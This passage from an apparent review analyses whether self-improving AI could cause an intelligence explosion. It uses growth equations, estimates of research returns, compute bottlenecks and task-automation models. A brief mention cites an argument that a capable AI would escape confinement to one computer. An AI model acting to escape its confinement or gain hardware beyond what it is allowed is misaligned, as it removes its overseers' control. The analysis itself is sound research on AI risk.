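Two of his other obstacles could stop self-improvement in practice. Minor errors might accumulate from one generation to the next until the system fails. An AI might also become too complex to understand itself, just as a squirrel cannot understand its own brain. Nobody has shown at what level of intelligence either problem would occur.

### Limits on power and bandwidth

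Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, tried to turn physical limits into tests that the operator of a data centre could carry out. Their starting point is an upper limit on the speed of improvement:

dI/dt ≤ Φ(I) × s(t)

Here s(t) is the maximum amount of useful processing the hardware can do per second at time t, and Φ(I) is how much an AI of capability I improves per unit of that processing. Electric power, memory bandwidth and communication bandwidth each limit s(t), and the lowest limit applies. The power limit is based on Landauer's principle that erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules. A one-gigawatt data centre could therefore erase at most about 3.5 × 10^29 bits per second.

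The framework's main theorem about physical limits rules out a finite-time singularity under two conditions. The hardware must do only a finite amount of processing in any finite time, which is true of every real data centre. In addition, the integral

∫ dI/Φ(I)

from the starting level to infinity must be infinite. It is infinite if Φ is proportional to I, or rises more slowly, and finite if Φ is proportional to I².

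Limits on power and bandwidth guarantee only the condition on processing. If s(t) stays at 1 forever and Φ(I) = I², the limit allows dI/dt = I², and an AI that starts at I = 1 reaches a singularity at t = 1 without using any more power. The result thus depends on how much more a smarter AI gets out of the same hardware, which can't be determined by measuring power use.

Passing the test would not rule out super-exponential growth either. For example, Φ(I) = I ln I satisfies the integral condition, but with s(t) = 1, capability could still rise from about 2.7 at t = 0 to about 1,600 at t = 2 and more than 500 million at t = 3.

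Jafari and colleagues propose to estimate the growth exponent from past records. If the exponent is at most 1 at all high levels of capability, there is no singularity. But the records cover only the levels AI has already reached. Ord stresses that whether a singularity occurs depends on the whole curve, including the part nobody has observed, so measurements over a finite range cannot confirm or rule one out.

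The estimate also depends on where the scale starts, because the framework sets capability to zero on a chosen reference date. If capability is growing exponentially, the true exponent is 1. But if we subtract the level on the reference date from all later levels, the estimated exponent is only 0.5 when capability has doubled since that date and 0.9 when it has risen tenfold, so an operator could mistake exponential growth for something much slower.

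### How high the ceilings are

Ord distinguishes six kinds of ceiling that might end an intelligence explosion. They probably lie at very different heights.

The highest ceiling is the limit of intelligence itself. Even an ideal reasoner would have to run experiments, would lose some unfair games and could not predict every chaotic system. The next ceiling is the limit on what intelligence can achieve with the available resources. Our solar system has one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, and expanding beyond it would be slow. Neither ceiling is a reason to expect progress to stop near the human level.

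Three other ceilings could be much lower. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may be far worse than the best possible algorithm. Genewein and colleagues think that AI might reach the natural limits of its current paradigm by the end of this decade. These two ceilings last only until someone invents a better kind of chip or algorithm, which a capable AI might help to do. Training data could also run short, especially for skills that people never put into words, which might leave the AI brilliant at some things but poor at others.

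The last possibility is that progress stalls even earlier because of a weakness in the AI that started the process, such as Yampolskiy's accumulating errors. This ceiling is the most useful to a sceptic because it could be close to the human level, but it is also the hardest to predict because it depends on the particular system's design.

Ord adds that the speed of progress may also have an upper limit, for example if every round of improvement must take at least some minimum time.

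For some tasks, we know roughly where the upper limit on performance is. Computers have solved draughts, so greater intelligence could not improve on their play. In chess, the program Komodo is rated 476 Elo points above the best human, so the limit is at least that high. There is much less evidence for AI research. Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than the human experts in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, so the limit for that skill on small problems is above the level those experts reached. Nobody knows how far above it is, or whether the same is true of the larger problems that AI companies work on.

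## The economists' model of research and the evidence that ideas get harder to find

Long before AI reaches any ceiling, progress could slow because the remaining improvements are harder to find. Economists have measured this effect in fields from farming to computer chips. The economist Charles Jones published an equation describing it in 1995, and many recent models of self-improving AI use that equation. It includes two kinds of diminishing returns, yet it allows an intelligence explosion once AI does the research.

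### Jones's equation

In the notation that Ord uses, the equation is

dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. L is the number of researchers, and δ sets how productive each of them is. The exponent λ accounts for researchers repeating each other's work. If λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ = 0.6, doubling the number makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast.

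The exponent β measures idea difficulty. Its effect is easiest to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the percentage growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = δL^λA^(−β)

If β = 0, a team of fixed size achieves the same percentage growth forever, but if β = 0.4, its growth rate falls by 24 per cent every time technology doubles.

Many growth models had assumed that β = 0, which implies that adding researchers permanently raises the growth rate. Jones pointed out that this conflicts with the historical record. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) reports that US research effort rose 23-fold after the 1930s, while productivity growth fell by almost half.

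With a fixed number of researchers, δL^λ is constant and the equation becomes the growth equation with p = 1 − β. Since β is positive, p is below 1 and growth is slower than exponential. For growth to stay exponential, L^λ must rise exactly as fast as A^β, which means

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of L

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r. If r = 2, technology doubles twice each time research effort doubles. When both have grown steadily, dividing technology's growth rate by that of research effort gives an estimate of r, even if nobody knows λ or β.

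Ord notes that, in Jones's original paper, better technology helped to supply the extra researchers by supporting a growing population, which in turn drove technology forward. This is also a feedback loop, but people take decades to raise and train.

### AI as the research workforce

Now suppose that AI can do all the research as well as people can. The size of the workforce then depends on how many AIs the available chips can run. If C is the computing power devoted to research and A is algorithmic efficiency,

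L = CA

Doubling the efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AIs. Putting CA in the place of L in Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ × A^(1−β) = δC^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If the stock of chips is fixed, C is constant and this is the growth equation with

p = 1 + λ − β

Growth is super-exponential if p is above 1, or equivalently if λ is greater than β, which makes r greater than 1. Each doubling of efficiency makes the next one 2^β times as hard, but it makes the enlarged workforce 2^λ times as productive. The next doubling therefore takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last.

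The table compares a human workforce of fixed size with an AI workforce that grows with efficiency. The two right-hand columns use the same two numbers but swap them.

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | λ = 0.4, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research, r | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| **Fixed human workforce:** growth exponent p | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Time for each doubling, compared with the last | 32% longer | 52% longer |
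| Time for ten doublings, compared with the first | 47 times | 122 times |
| **AI workforce:** growth exponent p | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Time for each doubling, compared with the last | 13% shorter | 15% longer |
| Time for ten doublings, compared with the first | 5.8 times | 20 times |

In the middle column, researchers duplicate each other's work and ideas keep getting harder to find. Progress slows down when people do the research, but when AI does it, progress accelerates so much that infinitely many doublings take only 7.7 times as long as the first. Diminishing returns alone therefore do not rule out an explosion. In the right-hand column there is no explosion, but the AI workforce still completes ten doublings, a gain of about a thousandfold, with far less slowing than the human workforce.

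The general version of Roth's model, in which research output rises as I^b and intelligence as R^a, has the same growth exponent as Jones's equation when b = λ and a = 1/β. Roth's square root corresponds to λ = 1 and β = 2, so r is 1/2. His best case, f(x) = x, corresponds to r = 1, but economists who use this equation to study AI treat r as something to estimate. In a later review of such models, Jones wrote that growth could speed up if machines replaced people in producing ideas.

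Since A measures efficiency, the AIs in this model become more numerous but individually no more intelligent. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion".

Ord considers the model something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and would presumably do so when that helped more than raising efficiency. This is reasonable if, as the model assumes, the first AIs can do all the research. If they lack some necessary ability, like the first-year students in Tadepalli's example, higher efficiency only adds more researchers who lack the same ability.

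### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

Thorstad uses the evidence that ideas get harder to find to argue against what he calls the singularity hypothesis. On this hypothesis, the general intelligence of self-improving AI grows at an accelerating rate for long enough to exceed the average person's by several orders of magnitude. He argues that this is an extraordinary claim, improbable before anyone looks at the evidence, and that its defenders have not produced strong enough evidence to overcome that low starting probability. He does not claim that it is physically impossible.

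Apart from the argument about the scale of intelligence, he has three reasons for doubt. Good ideas become harder to find. A single bottleneck, such as the time needed to build chip factories, could delay the whole process. Physical limits on energy, heat and transistor size will eventually slow growth.

He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy catches come first. One of his examples is drug development, where a billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one in the 2000s.

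Thorstad argues that AI researchers would not escape fishing-out, because it is a feature of problems, not of the agents who work on them. This is consistent with Jones's equation, where β has the same value whether people or AIs do the research, though L changes. Thorstad says in a footnote that his claim is about what fixed research inputs can achieve, whereas an explosion is supposed to come from growth in those inputs.

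He also argues that even slightly diminishing returns would severely slow progress when compounded over many rounds of self-improvement. This is true, but the growth of the workforce compounds as well. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4 again, after ten doublings of efficiency, a workforce of the original size would improve efficiency at only a sixteenth of the original percentage rate. But the AI workforce would be 1,024 times as large, and 64 times as productive after allowing for duplicated work, so efficiency would grow at four times its original percentage rate.

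### The 18-fold fall in research productivity

Thorstad tests whether AI might be an exception by looking at Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He cites the published version of the study of ideas, in which Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) report that this doubling takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

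In the working paper, Bloom and colleagues added up research spending by 30 semiconductor companies and 11 makers of manufacturing equipment, then divided the total by the wages of highly skilled workers to get an effective number of researchers. This number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while chip density kept growing by about 35 per cent a year. They define research productivity as the percentage growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers, so research productivity fell 18-fold, or by 6.8 per cent a year.

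In Jones's equation, these figures show that β is above zero. If λ = 1, β is 6.8/35, or about 0.2. The fall in productivity thus confirms that ideas got harder to find, but the same figures also give a value for r:

r = 35/6.8 ≈ 5

Between 1971 and 2014, chip density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled only about four times, so each doubling of density needed roughly 14 per cent more researchers than the last. If each doubling of density had also doubled the number of researchers, progress would have accelerated sharply. A lower value of λ would not change r, because the estimate of β would fall in the same proportion.

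Other ways of counting the research also put r above 1. When Bloom and colleagues counted only the share of spending related to semiconductors, research productivity fell eightfold, which implies an r of about 7. Under a broader definition, it fell 26-fold, which implies an r of about 5. When they counted only Intel's relevant research, it fell 347-fold, but r was still about 2.6.

Research productivity can therefore fall sharply during an intelligence explosion. In the example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the growth rate rises fourfold over ten doublings while the workforce grows 1,024-fold, so research productivity by this definition falls 256-fold. Someone who looked only at productivity would conclude that research was running out of ideas, even though progress was speeding up.

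This is because Bloom and colleagues count an idea as a proportional improvement. They acknowledge that their title would be more accurate as a question about whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* criticizes them for treating exponential growth as the natural baseline. Chips had become tens of millions of times as dense, so it is not surprising that doubling their density again took many more researchers than the first doubling.

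Their other results are much less favourable to an explosion. The next table shows some of their estimates of β, calculated with λ = 1. The last column is for a hypothetical case in which each field's output does that field's research, as AI might do AI research.

| Field | Yearly fall in research productivity | β | r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 6.8% | 0.2 | 5 | 0.57 times |
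| Market value of companies | 9.2% | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.93 times |
| Sales of companies | 11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.07 times |
| Whole US economy | 5.3% | 3.4 | 0.3 | 5.3 times |
| Corn yields (lower estimate) | 6.2% | 4.5 | 0.2 | 11 times |

Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the whole economy, but chips have by far the lowest β. Bloom and colleagues explain that productivity in chip research fell quickly because research effort, and with it the technology, grew quickly. Corn would support a sceptic's argument from past research better than chips would, but the sceptic would then have to show that AI research is more like plant breeding than chip design.

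Thorstad also uses the chip data against Bostrom. To support his case of falling recalcitrance, Bostrom supposed that roughly constant effort doubled the capacity of computers every 18 months. Thorstad is right that effort was not constant, since it rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. But density rose about three-million-fold over the same period, and so did the density gained per year. Recalcitrance in Bostrom's equation is effort divided by the speed of improvement, so it fell about 160,000-fold. It fell roughly as I^(−0.8) instead of I^(−1), so p is 1.8 instead of 2, and the model still has a singularity.

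Thorstad nevertheless concludes that the recalcitrance of intelligence rose strongly. His conclusion relies on a separate premise, that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware capacity. The 18-fold figure does not establish that premise, which depends on the scale of measurement.

Thorstad's reply to the philosopher David Chalmers is a better argument against relying on these estimates. Chalmers argued that greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, citing the difference between what Alan Turing and an average person could design. Thorstad answers that one example from the beginning of computing cannot show that the relationship will last through many rounds of improvement. Similarly, an r of 5 over four decades describes 21 past doublings and cannot show that the pattern will continue. Thorstad reports that most forecasters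 expect Moore's law to end this decade or think it already has. However, 21 doublings of AI's algorithmic efficiency would be a two-million-fold gain.

### Eth and Davidson's estimate for AI software

Evidence from chips and corn can't settle how hard it is to improve AI software. Eth and Davidson (2025) tried to estimate r for AI software directly in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought. They assumed that AI had fully automated AI research, so that it could replace any remote research worker at the leading companies, and that the stock of chips then stayed fixed.

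In their model, as in *Why AI may not foom*, progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the last. They call it a fizzle when each doubling takes longer than the last.

Eth and Davidson define r as the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. They can estimate r before AI takes over the research because human research also counts toward the total. Most of their figures came from the research group Epoch AI, which had compared improvements in several kinds of software with the growth of the research behind them.

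| Kind of software | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Eth and Davidson considered image recognition the most relevant of these. The computation needed to train its algorithms halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch measured research effort by counting researchers who published papers on both computer vision and deep learning, the technique behind modern AI. Its central estimate was 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. The last figure in the table is much cruder. Eth and Davidson divided a typical improvement in algorithms of 28 per cent a year by growth of about 7 per cent in the number of programmers and computer science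 graduates, and they advised readers to treat the result with particular caution.

They then raised the estimate for two reasons. Improvements that developers make after training, such as better prompts and tools, multiply the gains from better training and might double r. New abilities, which efficiency measures mostly miss, might double it again. Their best guess was then about 1 to 4. Holding the chips fixed would probably slow research because experiments need computing power, so they lowered the range to about 0.5 to 2.

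That range includes both outcomes, which are very different. The table shows how long a thousandfold gain in efficiency (ten doublings) would take if the first doubling took one month. Eth and Davidson thought complete automation might initially shorten the doubling time from about six months to one or two.

| r | Ten doublings if λ = 1 | Ten doublings if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85 years | 6.2 years |
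| 0.7 | 4.5 years | 21 months |
| 1 | 10 months | 10 months |
| 1.4 | 4.8 months | 6.7 months |
| 2 | 3.3 months | 5.2 months |

Eth and Davidson ignored duplication when they calculated how doubling times would change, so their calculation corresponds to the middle column. For a given r, more duplication makes an explosion more gradual and a fizzle less severe, but it does not change whether r is above or below 1.

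Even if progress slowed over time, it could be fast at first. With r = 0.7 and no duplication, the first five doublings would take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so AI software would improve about 30-fold in under a year. Eth and Davidson thought this might be comparable to the yearly progress of AI at the time from software, hardware and spending combined. They put the probability of a software intelligence explosion under their assumptions at between 30 and 60 per cent, though they hesitated to give a number in case readers took it too seriously.

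Eth and Davidson also cautioned that most of the data on image recognition concern the computation needed to train an AI, while the number of AIs that can do research depends on the computation needed to run each one. OpenAI had found that the two fell at nearly the same rate, but for only part of the period. The number of authors might also be a poor measure of research effort, for instance if the average quality of researchers changed. Training each new AI could take months, which would delay an explosion even if r were above 1. They also expected r to fall as software approached the limit of what a fixed amount of hardware can do, although they saw no reason for that limit to be only slightly above human ability.

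They were also unsure that a fixed number of doublings per doubling of effort is the right relationship. They found it more plausible than the alternatives, but called it one of the likelier sources of an error that would overturn their analysis.

The estimate of r depends as much on the adjustments as on the data. Epoch's figure for image recognition is above 1, but its uncertainty range extends below 1, and both the two doublings and the later reduction are educated guesses. A sceptic who rejected the doublings but accepted the reduction would get an r below 1, while someone who accepted the doublings and thought AI could make experiments much cheaper would get an r well above 1.

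Better statistical methods may not improve estimates from the existing records much. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), the survey of methods behind Epoch's figures, warns that sparse data and strong correlations between research effort and progress can make such estimates unreliable. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* finds a substantial probability that r is above 1 for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models, but attributes the estimates to weak data and badly specified models, and recommends targeted experiments instead.

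Computer chess is a partial exception, because Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* had unusually frequent measurements of progress for the chess program Stockfish. Chess is also the only field in the table of software estimates with a central value below 1. Eth and Davidson gave the chess estimate little weight because the algorithms that Epoch studied did not use deep learning.

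A further difficulty for deep learning is that researchers' computing power grew throughout the period. Eth and Davidson point out that each new scale of hardware may have made new, easy discoveries possible. If so, the past figures overstate how much progress the same researchers would have made with a fixed stock of chips.

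## Fixed resources: computer chips, human work and money

Eth and Davidson lowered their estimate of r because experiments need computing power, and in a software intelligence explosion the stock of chips stays the same. Jones's equation, when applied to an AI workforce, leaves out experiments. It gives a thousand AI researchers the same output whether or not they have to queue for the same chips to test their ideas. A sceptic could assume instead that every idea needs a test of a certain size, so that adding researchers would not help. Only the first of these assumptions allows an explosion, and most real research probably lies somewhere between them.

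### How easily labour replaces computing power

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. If σ is 0, research needs labour and computing power in fixed proportions, as a bicycle needs one frame and two wheels. If σ is above 1, research can keep growing with more of one input while the other stays fixed. For example, researchers might make up for limited computing power by thinking harder about which experiments to run.

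Most models use this formula for the research effort F that comes from computing power K and labour L:

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ is how much computing power matters at the start. At σ = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so economists use its limit, K^γ × L^(1−γ). In the table, K stays at 1, γ is 1/2, and only labour increases.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
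|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | no limit |

Research effort has a ceiling whenever σ is below 1, but the ceiling varies greatly with σ. With σ = 0.5, unlimited labour only doubles research effort. With σ = 0.9, it multiplies research effort by 512, though a thousandfold increase in labour falls far short of that limit. The ceiling also depends on γ, the weight on computing power. If γ is two-thirds, which is roughly computing power's share of research spending in an estimate that Tadepalli cites, the ceiling for σ = 0.9 falls from 512 to 38.

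Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this formula into Jones's equation and worked out when growth explodes if AI can replace human researchers and the chips are fixed. In the notation used so far, their conditions are:

- if σ > 1, λ > β
- if σ = 1, (1 − γ)λ > β
- if σ < 1, β < 0

If σ is above 1, the condition for an explosion is again that r exceeds 1. The earlier example, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, meets this condition, but the same values produce no explosion if σ = 1 and γ = 1/2, because half of 0.6 is less than 0.4. If σ is below 1, an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as technology advances. A human team of constant size could then produce an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

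### What four AI companies bought

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the past choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. If a company does its research as cheaply as it can, its purchases show how well one input replaces the other. When computing power becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to wages, the company should raise its computing power per researcher by σ per cent. They had 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. They took headcounts from a business database, wages from financial statements and job advertisements, and the price of computing from the cost of renting chips.

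They estimated σ in two ways. In the baseline, they measured research computing power in ordinary units of computation and found σ = 2.58 (standard error 0.34). At that value, labour is a good substitute for computing power. In the alternative, they measured how many experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models and found σ = −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all.

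A made-up example shows how one set of purchases can support both conclusions. Suppose the price of computing halves, wages stay the same, and a company responds by tripling its computing power per researcher. Calculated from computing power, σ is about 1.6. But suppose the company's newest model also takes four times as much computation to train as the last one. An experiment at the scale of the newest model then costs twice as much as a full-scale experiment did before, and the company can run three-quarters as many per researcher. If σ is calculated from the number of these experiments instead, it is about 0.4.

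Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, but the cost of a full-scale experiment rose faster than wages because models grew so quickly. The disagreement is therefore about how large experiments need to be. If researchers can learn enough from small ones, the fall in computing prices is what matters. If they have to test ideas at nearly full size, each new generation of models makes their experiments more expensive.

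The figures give some reason to doubt both estimates. If the baseline were correct, accounting for the size of the largest models should not have changed the estimate of σ, yet it reduced it to almost zero. The baseline also fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices differently. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, but 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold from the original baseline. With γ = 1/2, a σ of 0.89 would still allow research effort to grow to about 300 times its original level, so the practical difference could be small.

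A more serious weakness of the alternative is that its data contain no independent record of one of the two inputs, the number of full-scale experiments each company could run. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing power used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of experiments the same in every year, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their estimate could be badly wrong because of it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different figure for the same company and year, with final training runs using only 10 per cent of the computing power for research and development. An error in the ratio does no harm if it was the same every year, but nobody knows whether it was.

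Neither estimate of σ might apply during a software intelligence explosion. Between 2014 and 2024 the companies moved towards far more computing power per researcher. In an explosion they would move towards far more labour per chip, and σ could be different there. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

Even a σ of 0 would not rule out an explosion if AI could learn more from smaller experiments. Whitfill and Wu include a factor x for this. If researchers can extrapolate reliably from experiments a thousandth of the full size, x is 1,000, because they can run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one full-size experiment. A fixed x does not change the conditions for an explosion, but x could also rise as AI improves. Suppose x rises in proportion to A^m, AI labour is plentiful, and experiments are the only constraint. Research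 effort then also rises as A^m, and growth is super-exponential if λm is greater than β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, m has to exceed two-thirds. Jaffe and Sherburn measured an improvement of this kind, a more efficient use of chip time, though on problems that fit on a single chip.

### When some tasks still need people

Human work can be a bottleneck in the same way as chips. Under Amdahl's law, research runs at most ten times as fast if people must still do a tenth of the work, however fast AI does the rest. Tadepalli's model starts from the same idea but lets the human share shrink as AI improves, though never to zero.

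The model divides AI research into many tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power. An AI that writes better code with the same computing power counts as more efficient, not more capable. People and chips are fixed in number and go wherever they are most useful, so when AI takes over a task, the people who used to do it move to the remaining ones.

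Here σ measures how easily one research task can substitute for another, and Tadepalli assumes it is below 1. The next table uses σ = 0.5 and gives AI labour in multiples of the human workforce. People working alone produce 1 unit of research.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 10 times human labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 90% | 11 | 55 | 93 | 100 |
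| 99% | 11 | 101 | 926 | 10,000 |

If AI can do half of the tasks, a hundredfold increase in AI labour raises output from 3.6 to only 4, because people cannot keep up on the other half. Efficiency alone runs into this limit. In general, output with unlimited AI labour is

1/(1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

where α is the share of tasks AI can do. With σ = 0 this is Amdahl's law. With σ = 0.5 the ceiling is the square of Amdahl's, since plenty of work on the automated tasks partly makes up for less on the others.

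Gains in capability alone run into a different limit, the total amount of labour. If AI labour is only ten times human labour, raising the automated share of tasks from 90 to 99 per cent adds almost nothing to output. Output cannot exceed the combined labour of people and AI, which is 11 times human labour, and the same chips have to cover more tasks. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth because only they add AI workers in the model.

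To find out what happens as AI keeps improving, Tadepalli lets both depend on the level of technology A:

share of tasks only people can do = A^(−μ)

efficiency = cA^η

Each 1 per cent rise in A thus makes AI η per cent more efficient and shrinks the human share by μ per cent. In the long run, research output grows as A^η or as A^(μ/(1−σ)), whichever is slower. Putting the slower one into Jones's equation gives two conditions for an explosion, and both must hold:

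λη > β

λμ > (1 − σ)β

Dividing each left-hand side by the right-hand side gives the efficiency returns, λη/β, and the capability returns, λμ/((1 − σ)β). An explosion requires both to exceed 1. If one is 0.8, progress eventually slows down even if the other is 100. If both exceed 1, growth keeps accelerating and reaches a finite-time singularity, even though some human work is always necessary. A sceptic who argues that some human work will always remain therefore also has to show that it shrinks too slowly for an explosion.

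### Tadepalli's estimates

Tadepalli estimates the efficiency returns by dividing the growth rate of AI's efficiency by the growth rate of the research workforce. Efficiency rose about 2.5-fold a year, or 1.33 doublings, while staff at the leading laboratories rose about 2.4-fold, or 1.24 doublings. This gives an estimate of 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

The figure for efficiency is a weighted average of four measurements. The table gives the efficiency returns that each measurement implies on its own, using the same figure for staff.

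| Measurement | Weight | Yearly gain in efficiency | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of running AI at a fixed score on science questions | 1/2 | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Computation needed to train language models to a fixed standard | 1/6 | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Computation needed for image recognition | 1/6 | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Gains in language models that do not depend on scale | 1/6 | 1.1-fold | 0.10 |

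The last measurement is by Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older kinds of language model with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, but 2,700-fold of it came from changes whose benefit depends on how much computing power the model uses. The other changes contributed a factor of only about 2.6. If that is right, much of the progress in algorithms depended on companies buying more chips, and it could slow sharply if the supply of chips were fixed. The other three measurements come from years when computing power was growing, so they cannot rule this out.

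The figure for staff growth matters almost as much. Tadepalli also considers a broader measure of research inputs that includes computing power for experiments. It grows about a third faster than staff (1.15 against 0.86 in the same units), and using it would lower the efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.80. Counting research and engineering staff across the whole sector, who grow by only about 23 per cent a year, would instead raise the returns to about 4.4. Tadepalli's baseline counts only staff at the leading laboratories, although the main measurement of efficiency comes from openly released models, which can draw on published research from the whole sector.

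The capability returns are harder to estimate because nobody has a list of all the tasks in AI research. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizons, assuming that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. The calculation also depends on how research work is spread over short and long tasks. Among METR's test tasks, the amount of work in tasks longer than a given length falls by about 60 per cent each time that length doubles, so each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of what people still do. Horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of that growth to software rather than additional chips.

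The estimated capability returns are 3.45, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.60 to 8.22. No estimate of σ exists for AI research, so Tadepalli borrows a value of 0.61 from a model of the wider economy. This choice is not very important, because the capability returns would still be about 1.35 if σ were 0, meaning that no research task could make up for another.

The link between task length and automation is weaker. Tadepalli fitted the tail of the distribution to just 15 tasks that take people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, while much research has neither. If the tasks left to people are hard because they need judgement, not because they are long, the human share will shrink more slowly than we would expect from the time horizons.

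To combine these uncertainties, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values of the inputs.

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, so there is an explosion | 49% |
| Only capability improves fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency improves fast enough | 7% |
| Neither improves fast enough | 7% |

Knowing the exact rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24 per cent for the other five inputs together. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, while 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth produced one. Tadepalli warns that the 49 per cent figure is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs.

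Many of the simulations are also similar, even though some are classed as explosions and others are not. With returns of 1.07, each doubling of the accumulated research (after allowing for duplication) eventually raises the growth rate by only about 5 per cent. The median return in the simulations is 0.99 when the lower of the two returns is used, and at that value each doubling reduces the growth rate by less than 1 per cent. Both cases would look like exponential growth for a long time.

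Tadepalli's model includes the computing power that runs AI researchers but not the computing power for their experiments. If Whitfill and Wu's alternative estimate is right and nothing reduces the need for large experiments, none of the simulations would produce an explosion. The model also leaves out AI that chooses research directions better than any person, except as a gain in efficiency on that task.

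Bottlenecks can also occur inside the software. Cunningham and colleagues consider an AI that can improve only one of two algorithms that training depends on. If each algorithm uses half of the computation and the AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, total computation falls to 55 per cent of its original level. Even if that algorithm needed no computation at all, the total would only halve. Progress speeds up and then stalls unless AI starts to improve the other algorithm too. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts because AI is likely to help more with some parts of training than with others. Good training data might also run short, though they cite an argument that most progress in algorithms has made better use of existing data.

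### Letting the number of machines grow

Tadepalli holds the stock of chips fixed because chips are unlikely to be part of the self-improvement loop over the short periods that people worry about, though they would be over several years. The world's stock of AI computing power has also been growing fast, doubling every seven months since 2022, according to figures quoted by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*.

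Critics say that growth stops in the simple disproofs only because the AI never gets more hardware. Gwern makes this objection to Naam, arguing that assuming fixed resources might make sense for an AI permanently confined to one computer, but an AI that couldn't escape could hardly be very intelligent. Naam had acknowledged the assumption, noting that Baumbart's curves include the benefit of hardware an AI designs for itself but not of new hardware arriving over time.

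That omission accounts for the whole ceiling under the square law. In the version described earlier, an AI of level 1 can complete a design of difficulty 4, every AI starts from scratch, and the levels approach 4 without passing it. If each generation instead has twice the computing power of the one before, the first AI still designs one of level 2. That second AI is twice as intelligent as the first and has twice the computing power, so it can complete a design of difficulty 16, which corresponds to level 4. The level 4 AI then designs one of level 8, and intelligence keeps doubling with every generation.

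In this example the extra computing power comes from outside, as it would if the chip industry kept expanding for its own reasons. A more powerful loop appears if the AI helps to produce the machines. Take Roth's square-root case, where I = √R and intelligence grows linearly. Let M be the number of machines, each running one copy of the AI, and let the machines also build more machines:

dR/dt = M × I

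dM/dt = sM × I

The constant s is the number of machines they build for each unit of research. If s = 1 and everything starts at 1, M always equals R, so dR/dt = R^1.5. Intelligence is then 1/(1 − t/2), which passes every finite level before t = 2. The table compares this with Roth's original case and with machines a hundred times as hard to build.

| Time | Fixed number of machines | Machines build machines (s = 1) | Machines build machines slowly (s = 0.01) |
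|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
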